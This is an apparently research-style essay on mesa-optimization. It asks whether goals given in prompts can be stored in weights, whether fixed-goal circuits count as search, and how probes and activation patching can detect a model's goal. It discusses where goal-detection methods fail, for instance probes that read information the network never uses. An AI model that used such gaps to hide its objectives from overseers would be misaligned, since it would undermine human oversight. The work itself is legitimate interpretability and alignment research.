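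One way around this is to change the type of attention. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) starts with linear attention, which leaves out softmax, and adds a bias matrix b. The head's output is Q(KᵀV + b), where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values it calculates from its input. KᵀV is a sum with one term for each token, and each term depends only on its own token. A fixed prompt X′ therefore always adds the same matrix, W_Kᵀ X′ᵀ X′ W_V, to the sum. Adding that matrix to b instead gives exactly the same output without the prompt.

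The extra bias is necessary because when the remaining input is all zeros, KᵀV is zero whatever the existing weights are, while the prompt's contribution generally isn't. For ordinary softmax attention, Chen and colleagues only have an approximate method. When they tried it on GPT-2, the model kept some of the information from the prompt.

### Writing a prompt as a weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that changing the weights of the next MLP can exactly reproduce the effect of any part of a prompt on a given token. This more general result seems to remove the difference between a goal in the prompt and a goal in the weights.

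The algebra is short. Vectors are columns here. Let a be the attention layer's output for some token when part of the prompt is missing, and let a + δ be the output when it is there. The MLP begins by multiplying this by a weight matrix W. We want a matrix M that makes up for the missing part, so that

(W + M)a = W(a + δ)

This simplifies to Ma = Wδ. One solution is

M = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying M by a confirms the formula, since aᵀa = ‖a‖² and the result is therefore Wδ. The formula works whenever a is not zero, and it gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. M is a rank-one matrix, which means it is a single column times a single row. Adding M to W doesn't change the result for any vector at right angles to a.

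In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP and goes straight into the residual stream, so δ is missing there too. Adding δ to the MLP's output bias fixes this. Dherin and colleagues tested the formulas on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for blocks like those in Google's Gemma models.

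Not every goal in a prompt is a goal in the weights written differently, because M depends on a, and δ usually changes too. Both a and δ come from the rest of the input, so a different input needs a different M.

In a made-up two-dimensional example of the problem, W is the identity matrix and the goal token always adds δ = (0, 1).

| Attention output without the goal, a | Change the formula gives, M | What M adds to this input |
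|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | [[0, 0], [1, 0]] | (0, 1) |
| (0, 2) | [[0, 0], [0, ½]] | (0, 1) |

Each matrix works for its own input, but on the second input the first matrix adds (0, 0), as if there were no goal. The matrix [[0, 0], [1, ½]] works for both inputs, but on a third input, (1, 2), it adds (0, 2), which is twice the correct amount. A bias of (0, 1) is correct for all three inputs.

The five-node network is like this example because a fixed goal token always adds the same thing to the slot, so it can store the goal as a bias and doesn't need the rank-one matrix. A fixed bias also fails when δ varies with the input.

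Real models need many of these matrices. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the update differs across token positions and blocks. Dherin and colleagues call the weight change implicit because the network never makes it. Calculating it requires first running the network with the prompt. If the user then deletes the goal token, the weights are unchanged and contain no trace of which goal it named.

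Researchers can look for one fixed weight change that works reasonably well for many inputs. Dherin and colleagues calculated the exact changes for up to 100 sample inputs and found the single matrix that fitted them best. They tested it in a one-layer transformer on 100 inputs not used for the fit. The more samples they used, the closer the output came to that of the model with the full prompt. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) also replaces the token-by-token changes with one vector and one matrix, because changes that must be recalculated for every token are impractical to store. If such a fixed change contained a goal, the goal would be in the weights, though only approximately.

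### Training a prompt into the weights

The usual way to move a prompt into a trained model's weights is further training, using a method called context distillation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) is an early source for it. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it as using the same language model in two roles, teacher and student. Only the teacher is given the prompt, and training adjusts the student's weights until it behaves as if it had been given the prompt too.

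*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) presents a variant in which the student generates whole responses without the prompt. Training then reduces the gap between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The trained student no longer needs the prompt, but each new prompt requires its own round of training, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) calls too slow for interactive use.

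For the five-node network, the teacher would be the original network with E as its last token, and the student would get the same prompts without that token. Training would reward the student only for making the same moves as the teacher, so it might end up with a constant in the goal slot or with the goal merged into other weights. If all the training prompts used the same graph, the four-row table would be enough to match the teacher. The compiler's labels would no longer be reliable, so the builder would have to examine the trained network to find out what it had learned.

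*When Context Returns* (2026) reports that a distilled student can do worse when it gets the original prompt again. A hand-built network can have a similar problem if the builder adds a constant E to the goal slot but forgets to remove the head that reads position 9. When a prompt ends in D, the slot holds both D and E. The sweep spreads from both ends of the line and reaches B and C in the same round, so from A the network outputs an even mixture of the two moves.

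## Whether a circuit with one fixed goal still performs search

When the prompt ends in E, the original five-node network takes E as its target and works out a route to it, which most people would call search. It is less clear whether a version with E stored in its weights still searches, even if it makes the same moves. People who study inner objectives have disagreed about a very similar case, a single attention layer that carries out one step of learning.

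### An attention layer that takes a learning step

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives hand-calculated weights for this layer. The prompt contains N examples, each with an input x and a label y, followed by a new input whose label the network has to predict. The prediction is Wx, and a good W makes the squared error on the examples small:

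L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

Gradient descent improves W by repeatedly moving it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With step size η, one step from a starting value W₀ changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

This sum has one term per example, so an attention head without softmax can compute it. Each token holds a pair (x, y). The key and query matrices keep only x, and the value matrix turns each pair into its current error, W₀x − y. After multiplying by η/N, the head adds −ΔWx to the label part of every token. The new input starts with −W₀x in place of a label, so it ends up with −(W₀ + ΔW)x. Flipping the sign gives the prediction after one step of learning.

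Suppose W₀ is 0, η is 0.4 and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). The errors are −2 and −4, so ΔW is 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2. For a new input of 3, the layer predicts 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained layers of this type on regression problems. The trained weights matched the hand-built ones, apart from differences in scaling that don't affect the output. They concluded that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers. *Paper*, a forum post about the work, quotes the commenter davidad, who took the work as strong evidence that "mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

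It is uncertain how far this extends to large language models. In *Position*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared gradient descent with how LLaMA-7B, a model trained on natural text, learns from examples in its prompt. They found that the two changed the model's outputs differently, and they call the equivalence of the two an open hypothesis.

### The objection that the label is empty

*Paper* also quotes a commenter called nostalgebraist, who denies that even the small hand-built layer is an optimizer. The argument goes roughly like this:

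1. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an optimizer needs an objective that it explicitly represents.
2. The layer has no such objective. It computes one particular function, which happens to be the gradient of squared error, and has no procedure for taking the gradient of other functions.
3. So nobody can switch it to another loss, such as absolute error. Someone could build a similar layer for absolute error, but that layer would just have a different function built in.
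4. If a program can count as an optimizer without being able to adapt to a new objective, then every program counts. For any program, we can choose a function that is highest when the program does exactly what it does.
5. So it is "vacuous" to call the layer an optimizer.

nostalgebraist is happy to say that the layer implements "gradient descent on squared error", provided this names one fixed procedure. It would be wrong to say that the layer has a general method, gradient descent, and applies it to squared error.

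The third step is convincing for absolute error. The slope of the absolute error depends only on the sign of each error. In the example, both slopes are therefore −1, ΔW is 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 0.6, and the prediction is 1.8. Without softmax, the layer can only add and multiply numbers from its tokens, so no choice of weights makes it compute a sign.

Other types of layer can handle more losses. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) replace the softmax in attention with ReLU and prove that L + 1 layers can approximate L steps of gradient descent on any convex loss whose slope is close to a sum of ReLU terms, with one head per term. For example, a smoothed absolute error could have the slope ReLU(r + 1) − ReLU(r − 1) − 1 for an error r, which equals r for small errors and stays at 1 or −1 for large ones. This loss would take three heads, and their weights would fix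 it, as nostalgebraist expects.

I find the fourth step less convincing.

 

The fourth step is true if we consider only behavior. Hubinger and colleagues make nearly the same point when they note that a bottle cap perfectly "optimizes" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. They respond by looking inside the system for an objective that its algorithm actively uses. This test already excludes a function that someone makes up afterwards, because that function plays no part in the program's computation. The argument therefore needs the further premise that only a replaceable goal can separate real objectives from made-up ones.

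Partial evaluation also poses a problem for the objection. nostalgebraist contrasts programs that take a function f and an input x with programs that take only x and have f built in. But partial evaluation can build f into a general program without changing its outputs for that f. In version 1 of the five-node network, where a constant puts E in the goal slot, the rest of the sweep is no simpler than before. If an optimizer must have a replaceable goal, a network can stop being one when its builder removes a token that never changed. nostalgebraist could accept this, since a system's ability to adapt depends partly on what it would do with other goals.

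### How much has to be replaceable

The post's author agreed that it makes sense to think of an optimizer as a retargetable search, but was unsure about the details. The author asked whether a circuit would count as retargetable if a prompt could switch it between three losses, such as absolute error, squared error and the largest single error, or if only changing a parameter inside the network could do so. The author also asked how much of a circuit can change before it becomes a new circuit.

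A network that Bai and colleagues constructed comes close to taking its goal from the prompt. It examines the examples in its prompt, then performs linear regression if the labels are continuous and logistic regression if they are classes. These methods minimize different losses, but the user can't add a third. If choosing between built-in losses is enough to make a network retargetable, then two fixed programs and a switch would also count.

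At the other extreme, some hand-built networks take a whole program as input. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes a 13-layer network that runs in a loop and takes its instructions from the input. With the same weights, it can act as a calculator or run a learning algorithm. *Loom* (2026) also describes a computer that uses the same weights for every program and stores the program in the network's state. A user could give such a network almost any objective, but it searches only when its program does, so a replaceable goal is not sufficient for search.

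The gradient layer's objective is also less fixed than the objection suggests. With the labels 2 and 4 in the prompt, the squared error is lowest at W = 2. With the labels 3 and 6, the error is lowest at W = 3, and the layer, with its weights unchanged, predicts 9 for an input of 3. The weights fix squared error as the criterion, but the prompt determines which W minimizes it. Similarly, in the five-node network with its goal in the prompt, the last token specifies the target, but the weights fix the requirement to reach it by a shortest path. If a fixed criterion disqualifies the gradient layer, it disqualifies this network too.

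Changing one internal number can also change the layer's loss. The value matrix multiplies each label by −1. If we change that factor to −2, the errors become W₀x − 2y, and the layer takes a gradient step toward predicting twice the label. In the example, it predicts 12 instead of 6. One could call this the same optimizer with a new objective, or a new layer with a different function built in.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* treats retargetability as a matter of degree. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from many starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent and recovers if someone overwrites its current estimate. Nostalgebraist would not call this program an optimizer, because its gradient formula is hard-coded.

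Flint separately asks whether a tiny change could give the system a new target. A few changes to memory might be enough for a robot that moves a vase, but generally no tiny change would work for a ball rolling into a valley. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require the same genetic edit in every cell.

The stored-goal versions of the five-node network also differ in how much the builder has to change to give them a new goal. In version 1, the builder can change the goal from E to D by moving one nonzero weight to the slot's "D" dimension. In version 2, which has no slot, the builder has to change all three parts of the network that read E's token dimension. If only the first attention head changes, the network moves from A to B and stops, one step short of D. In version 3, the table of answers, the builder has to change every row. The post's author suspected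 that there may be no clear cutoff between retargeting a circuit and replacing it, as with other terms in alignment research, such as "agent".

### Search as something that takes a goal

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The path-finding algorithm A* is an example because it accepts any start and end point in a graph.

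Wentworth's definition leaves open how a search process finds its plan. We check whether a search works by looking at the consequences of the plan it returns, and the process doesn't have to list complete plans and score each one. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first look for a free hour, then choose whichever store is closest to where they will be at that time.

A table can imitate search on a small scale. The 20-row table for the five-node graph takes any goal and start and gives the right first move, with no search at run time. Wentworth's requirement of a broad range makes such tables impractical but doesn't exclude them in principle. The definition covers only general-purpose search, which Wentworth contrasts with a "hardcoded optimizer", so a circuit with one goal could fail the definition and still optimize.

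*Searching for Search*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, raises doubts about the concept of search itself. Familiar search algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them and use the results to improve the next candidates. People often search differently, for instance by looking for constraints that rule out many plans at once. There is also disagreement about whether gradient descent, which the attention layer performs, counts as search.

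The post suggests counting how far a process narrows down the possibilities. Picking one of 2ᴺ candidates takes N bits of optimization. From A, the five-node network chooses between two neighbors, which takes one bit. The sweep produces that bit during the run, whereas in version 3 the builder produced it earlier and stored the answer.

*Searching for Search* argues that general-purpose search can't have its target built in, but that a system trained for only one target may still benefit from a retargetable search if it breaks its problem into subproblems with their own targets. Even version 2 has a reusable part, since the rule that spreads marks to neighbors works for any set of marked nodes, though the first marks always come from E. The post notes that nobody yet knows what form the target would take in a learned search or how the rest of the search would use it.

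### The definitions applied to the five-node network

None of these authors discusses the five-node network, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions. The columns cover Hubinger and colleagues, nostalgebraist and Wentworth, in that order.

| Circuit | Searches using an explicit objective | Can adapt to a new goal | Takes a goal as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the prompt | yes | yes, any of five nodes | yes, on a very small scale |
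| Version 1: constant in the slot | yes | only if someone edits a weight | no, but the part after the slot does |
| Version 2: goal merged into the matrices | depends on what counts as explicit | only if someone edits three parts | no |
| Version 3: table of answers | no | only if someone replaces the answers | no |

Flint's definition would include all four networks. If we use any of them repeatedly to move around the example graph, it reaches E from every start, even if we move it to another node along the way. The definition is therefore useful for describing behavior, but we can't use it to determine whether a network performs search internally.

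Version 2 is the hardest case because it runs the whole sweep, but no variable holds E. If an explicit objective requires a separate representation of the target, version 2 has no explicit objective. But an objective function is usually just something that scores each option, and version 2 does compute scores. After the sweep, each node's count of marks is 4 minus its distance from E, and the network uses these counts to choose its move.

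Flint's square-root program is similar. One line calculates the value of the objective, but nothing uses the result. Without that line, the program would still find the same answer using only the gradient, so it would be odd if deleting the line meant the program no longer performed search.

Whether the network computes and uses scores therefore seems a better test for search than whether it has a separate variable for the target. This test also distinguishes version 2 from version 3, which behave differently when the graph changes. If the last edge in the prompt is B–E instead of C–E, version 2 moves from A to B, because B is now the neighbor closer to E. Version 3's table still gives C, which is now a dead end.

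## Detecting a goal that changes with the prompt

To train a probe, a researcher needs many runs of a network and a correct label for each one. When the goal comes from the prompt, the goal token is the label. For the five-node network, the researcher can keep the edges the same, vary the start and the goal, save the activations, and train a probe to predict the goal from them. The goal must vary across runs so that the probe can learn to distinguish one goal from another.

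Suppose a linear probe reads only the vector at position 0 and scores each possible goal with a weighted sum of the activations. Before the first attention layer, this vector holds only the token A and its position, so the probe is right one time in five if all five goals are equally common. After that layer, the goal slot at position 0 holds the goal, and the probe can get every run right by reading five numbers.

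### A patch between two runs

Activation patching compares two runs, which here can differ in a single token. With the usual edges and start A, the network moves to B when the goal is D and to C when the goal is E. The researcher saves the goal slot from the "goal E" run after the first attention layer. Then they repeat the "goal D" run, but overwrite the goal slot at all ten positions with the saved numbers before the first MLP.

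The first MLP now compares each token with E, so it marks position 7, the only E in the prompt. The sweep then runs as it does for goal E, and the network moves to C even though the prompt still ends in D.

The place and time of the patch matter, as these variations on the same experiment show:

| Where the researcher writes "E" in the "goal D" run | First move |
|---|---|
| slot at all positions, before the first MLP | C |
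| slot at position 9 only, before the first MLP | B |
| slot at position 7 only, before the first MLP | an even mixture of B and C |
| slot at positions 5 and 7, before the first MLP | C |
| slot at all positions, after the first MLP | B |

Patching the slot has an effect only at positions 5 and 7, where the edge list mentions D and E. A patch at position 9 does nothing. Because the goal token is at position 9, that is the natural place to try first, and someone who tried only that position might wrongly conclude that the slot has no effect.

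The last row shows how a probe can mislead. Only the first MLP reads the slot, but no later layer erases it, so a probe on any later layer can still read the goal perfectly from numbers that no longer affect the output.

### Reading a word of the prompt

More seriously, a probe can find information the network doesn't use. Suppose a network has a constant E in its goal slot and a head that copies the last token into five spare dimensions that nothing reads. A probe trained to predict the last token would always be right, but it would reveal nothing about the goal, because the network would aim for E whatever the prompt said.

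*High-level interpretability*, a post that describes probes on agents trained to find cheese in mazes, treated probe scores as a stand-in for mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A commenter objected that this can't be right because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) also discusses. If a network computes its activations H from the input X alone, then for any concept G,

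I(G; H) ≤ I(G; X)

so the activations never hold more information about a concept than the input does. The post now has a note conceding the point.

With five equally common goals, identifying one takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The prompt names the goal, so it already contains all 2.32 bits, and no layer can contain more. Mutual information therefore can't single out the layers that use the goal. This limit applies to the prompt as a whole, but a single position can gain information when attention moves it from another position, as happens at position 0 in the first layer.

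The commenter suggested that probes measure "usable" information instead. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define this relative to a limited family V of predictors, such as all linear probes:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the lowest average prediction loss the family can achieve without X, and the second is the lowest with X. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decrypting a text, which adds nothing to the text but lets a reader use what it contains.

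The prompt determines the correct first move in the five-node graph, but if the edges vary, a linear probe on the prompt cannot recover that move. By the end of the run, the transformer has computed the move, and a linear probe can read it. A probe score that rises through the layers can therefore be evidence of computation, although for the goal itself the transformer only copied a token.

### What controls can rule out

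A probe may succeed partly because of its own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, each word gets a random label, and the same kind of probe can learn to predict these labels only by memorizing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

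This control would not work for the five-node goal. If each node gets a random label, a linear probe can learn all five labels from the one-hot slot, so it scores 100% on both the real task and the control task. Its selectivity is then zero, even though the slot holds the goal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also supports using baselines for probes, but makes a related criticism of control tasks, which is that the best model for one only memorizes.

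Shuffling the goal labels among runs works better here because it breaks the link between the label and the prompt. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels among whole sequences. On a task of telling whether a count is odd or even, its control probes stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, close to guessing, while the real probes got almost everything right.

A shuffle can also account for shortcuts. If the start and goal are always different nodes, a probe that reads only the start can guess the goal correctly one time in four instead of one in five. Shuffling the goals only among runs with the same start gives the right baseline. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar shortcut available, since they could score well just by working out a state's position and predicting that position's success rate. One of the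 paper's controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

None of these shuffles would reveal that the copy of the last token is idle, because the information the probe is meant to detect is present in that copy. Patching would reveal it, because overwriting the spare dimensions leaves the move unchanged, while overwriting the goal slot with D changes it.

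A successful patch shows that the slot controls the move, but not whether the network seeks or avoids the node in the slot. In the five-node network with its final comparison flipped, the same patch changes the first move from C to B, and the researcher has to look at the direction of that change to see that the network is moving away from the target. *High-level interpretability* acknowledges that its probes can't tell "go to the cheese" from "avoid the cheese" either.

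### Trained networks that find paths

The five-node network's builder gave it a goal slot, but small transformers trained on similar prompts sometimes develop something close to one.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer model on trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the edges, a goal and the root, and the model outputs the path from root to goal. It found the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Brinkmann and colleagues also trained a linear probe to read the goal from the positions where the model writes its path. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, was 0.03 before the first layer and 1.00 after it.

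That alone would show only that the first layer copies a word of the prompt, but Brinkmann and colleagues also found that later layers climb the tree from the goal, one level per layer. To test this, they replaced an attention head's output with its output on a different tree. If a head in layer ℓ passes on only the node ℓ − 1 steps above the goal (the goal itself when ℓ = 1), swapping between two trees that share this node should not hurt performance. The swaps preserved close to 100% of the model's performance on paths of up to five steps, which is good evidence that the heads pass on this node and little else that affects performance.

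On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes, at positions whose tokens it no longer needs, and then joins the pieces. Patching those positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps and a large effect on paths longer than five. When joining the pieces isn't enough, the model uses a rule of thumb that favors children of the current node that have children of their own. A researcher who reads the goal correctly on these longer paths therefore learns less about how the model chose its move.

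*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains why working backward from the goal makes sense on a tree. A node can have several children but only one parent, so there is only one path up from the goal.

How a model is trained can determine whether it reads the goal early. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares next-token training with training to predict several tokens ahead, on graphs where several paths lead out from a center. When the multi-token model has to choose a path, its first layer attends sharply to the end node, a pattern absent from the next-token model. Two networks can therefore get the same prompts, and only one may have an early goal-reading head for a detector to find.

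Saparov and colleagues found a different kind of search in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). Their prompts also name a start and a goal, but their analysis suggests that the model works on every node at once. For each node, it keeps a set of the nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so they can double in size. Their method detected this algorithm in the trained models but not in an untrained control.

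If these sets depend only on the edges, they are the same whichever goal the prompt names. Patching them between two runs with different goals would then change nothing, and the researcher would have to look for the goal where the model uses the sets to pick its answer. This is an inference from the algorithm, and Saparov and colleagues did not run this patching test. They found that small transformers rarely learned the task on larger graphs, and that making the models bigger didn't help.

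*Spectral Journey* (2025) describes another solution, in which a transformer finds shortest paths using distances between learned embeddings of edges. A researcher who expected this model to sweep through the graph would look for the wrong computation.

In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, Michael Ivanitskiy's team described maze prompts that list the connections between cells, then the origin and the target. They guessed that some layers might represent the target explicitly, and planned to look for this representation with patching and other tools. Later results are mostly about the map of the maze. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) report in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* that Ivanitskiy's later work with linear probes could not isolate features that affected the model's behavior.

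Spies and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to represent activations using a small number of active features. They found features for individual connections in the maze. When they switched on the feature for a missing connection, the model often behaved as if the connection existed. Switching features off was less effective.

Spies and colleagues' two models also show why intervening along a probe's direction can work poorly. One model uses a single feature for each connection, while the other combines a feature for the specific connection with a general feature shared by all connections. They think a linear probe on the second model would find a direction that mixes the two features, so changing the activations along it would also disturb the general one. The same could happen with a goal, though their experiments did not cover the target.

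### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for a goal given in the prompt. The prompt contains a grid of symbols, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for walls, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasons in text and then outputs one move (up, down, left or right).

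The grids ranged in size from 7×7 to 15×15 and in layout from open floors to mazes. On the smallest grids 97.3% of moves were optimal, and on the largest 78.7% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on activations from the last few tokens before the reasoning and the last few after it. One probe takes the activations and a pair of coordinates and predicts what is in that cell. Others predict the next moves or the distance to the goal.

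| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| contents of a cell | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| next move (25% by chance) | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| distance to the goal | off by 3.16 steps on average | off by 2.67 steps on average |

The cell probe tended to label several cells near the goal as the goal, but its single best guess was less than two steps from the goal on average, even on the largest grids. The probe was a small neural network and reached 75.7% accuracy on 11×11 grids, while a linear probe reached only 39.1%. Before the model reasoned, the best decoder predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

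Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid toward the next move. That may be right, but the second row of the table has a simpler possible explanation. By the end of its reasoning, the model has often chosen a move and may have written it down. A probe could then be recovering a word from that reasoning, much as a goal probe can recover a word from the prompt.

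They also used the decoded maps to explain mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the map the probe decoded, which suggests that the model was sometimes pursuing the goal with a faulty map. But between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size. The model evidently had better information than the probe found, so I would not treat the decoded map as a reliable record of the model's internal map.

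The causal tests were less encouraging. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in 7×7 grids so that the correct move changed, then patched activations between the two versions. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, whether they patched the grid tokens or the tokens where the probes had worked. Patching all layers at once did change it. In a control where both versions had the same correct move, the model's move stayed the same in all 144 cases, so the patches were not simply breaking the model.

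Arghal and colleagues suggest that the relevant information is spread across layers. The five-node patches suggest another explanation: some of the single-layer patches may have come after the model had already read that information. Patching every layer at the grid tokens can't distinguish between these explanations, because it is close to replacing the grid in the prompt. So the study shows that probes can decode the goal's approximate location, but it doesn't show that the model uses the probed activations.

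### The useless key

In another test, Arghal and colleagues added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of all its moves, 97.2% were optimal, and 75% of the rest went toward the key.

In a third grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without the key.

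Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, the weights also supply a small goal, which a probe for the location of G would not detect.

But the prompt itself may have caused the agent to move toward the key. It explains that keys open doors and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. A model that applies these instructions too broadly would also go for the key when there is no door. The 75% figure also needs a baseline, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to any given object.

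Two changes to the prompt would help separate the explanations. The first leaves the key in the grid but removes the instructions about picking it up. If the model still goes out of its way to get the key, the association probably comes from training. The second keeps the instructions but gives the object a made-up name. If the model goes just as far out of its way to get the renamed object, the instructions are probably enough to explain the behavior.

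### When the goal is a pointer

*Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* suggests that a model whose goal is easy to change might represent its objective as variables. The goal slot is such a variable, but it holds only the current target. Across prompts, the network pursues whichever node is at position 9, and the first attention head's weights contain that rule.

A trained model's objective might likewise be a pointer to something in its environment. A detector would then have to find both the pointer's current target and the mechanism that sets it. If it found only the target, an overseer could read the target during a run but couldn't predict it for a new prompt.

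In the five-node network, the pointer is easy to find. The researcher changes the ten tokens one at a time and reads the slot after each change. Only a change at position 9, the last position, affects the slot, so a new prompt that ends in B will put B there.

Detecting a goal that changes with the prompt is harder in GPT-OSS-20B, because the model might head for whatever the instructions call the goal, or it might head for the letter G. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, both rules lead to the same cell, so a probe for the goal's location would score equally well under either. Ivanitskiy's team describe a similar risk in mazes, where a model could learn to go to the top right corner because the target happened to be there during training.

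A researcher could tell the two rules apart with a prompt that marks the goal with X and leaves a G elsewhere in the grid as a decoy. Probes might locate both symbols, since both are in the prompt, so the researcher would also have to move each symbol in turn and see which move changes the model's path.

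## Detecting a goal that never changes

A probe can't learn to detect a network's goal if the goal is the same on every run. Suppose a researcher collects a thousand runs of the five-node network with E stored in its weights, and labels each run with its goal. Every label is E, so a probe can score 100% by always predicting E, without using the activations. It would score just as well on activations from a network with no goal if those were also labeled E.

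A goal with only one possible value carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information, so the mutual information between the goal and the activations is zero. This is true even in version 1, where the goal slot holds "E" at every position on every run.

Searching for numbers that never change is not enough to identify the goal, because a network has many of them. Tracr's `one` dimension always holds a 1, and the dimensions that encode position hold the same values at a given position on every run. Patching the goal's slot from one run into another doesn't help either, because the slot holds the same value in both. Version 2, which merges the goal into the matrices, and version 3, which stores a table of answers, have no slot to patch.

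When the goal never changes, the researcher can look for something else that varies, such as a quantity the network computes from its goal, or a second model with a different goal. Or they can read the weights directly or work backward from the model's behavior.

### Traces of a fixed goal during a run

A thermostat also has a fixed goal. It compares a constant target temperature with the current reading to decide whether to turn on the heating. The researchers who probed the cheese-seeking maze agents use this example to explain what they look for. Any system that picks actions to reach a target must contain some information about the target, or it couldn't tell useful actions from useless ones. The information must be there before the system reaches its target, so an overseer might be able to read it in time to step in.

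They expect run-time information, such as the target's current location, to be easier to detect than a stored constant. But run-time values computed from a constant can reveal it. Suppose a thermostat subtracts its target, 20 °C, from each reading. For readings of 15, 18 and 23, it gets −5, −2 and 3. The target never varies, but a plot of these results against the readings crosses zero at 20.

The maze experiments look for traces of this kind. The network gets a picture of a whole maze where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. The goal is always the cheese, but the cheese is in a different place in each maze, so a probe can learn to predict its location.

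The researchers compared three networks with the same architecture. One had learned to go to the cheese, another to go to the top right corner, and the third had random weights. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese better in the cheese-seeking network than in the other two, as the researchers had predicted. Some probes beat the baseline even on the random network, probably because its layers pass parts of the picture along. A probe score therefore means little unless it is compared with scores from other networks.

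They then added a red gem to the mazes. In the middle and later layers of the cheese-seeking network, probes could locate the cheese and the mouse, but they located the gem about as poorly as they did in the random network. This might be partly because the gem is harder than the cheese for probes to locate from the picture itself. But the mouse is harder still, and probes on the later layers locate it well.

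This suggests a crude test for a hidden goal. If the gem gets a higher score than the cheese, an overseer would assume that the network's goal is the gem and shut the network down. The researchers offer the test only as a demonstration. An overseer would need a list of possible goals in advance. The test also doesn't work for the corner-seeking network, because the researchers found that all the networks represented the location of the top right corner.

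A similar test should work on versions 1 and 2 of the five-node network. In both, a node's count of marks reflects its distance from E. A researcher could treat each of the five nodes as a candidate goal, compute every node's distance from it in many different graphs, and train a probe to predict those distances. The probe for E should do best, because the network already computes distances from E and doesn't need distances from the other nodes.

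This method only works if the graphs vary. In the example graph, the distances from D are always 0 for D, 1 for B, 2 for A, 3 for C and 4 for E. A probe can memorize these five numbers and look them up from the token alone, so every candidate would get a perfect score. Version 3 works on only one graph and computes no distances, so this method can't detect its goal.

### Comparing two models

A goal constant within one model can still differ between models. If a builder compiles version 1 once with goal E and once with goal D, the two networks differ only in the weights from `one` to the slot's "E" and "D" dimensions. In versions 2 and 3, they differ in the parts the builder would have to edit to change the goal.

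Trained models are much messier than hand-built ones. One researcher tried to isolate the objective of a small reinforcement-learning model by training it for a long time on one reward, then training it further on a second reward in the same environment. The model should have learned the environment well in the first stage, so the second stage might mainly change its objective. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones would then isolate the objective.

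It didn't work. The researcher thinks the model probably doesn't compute its behavior on each run from an objective and its knowledge of the environment. Training changes the behavior directly and may also change how the model represents its environment, so the weight difference mixes these changes together.

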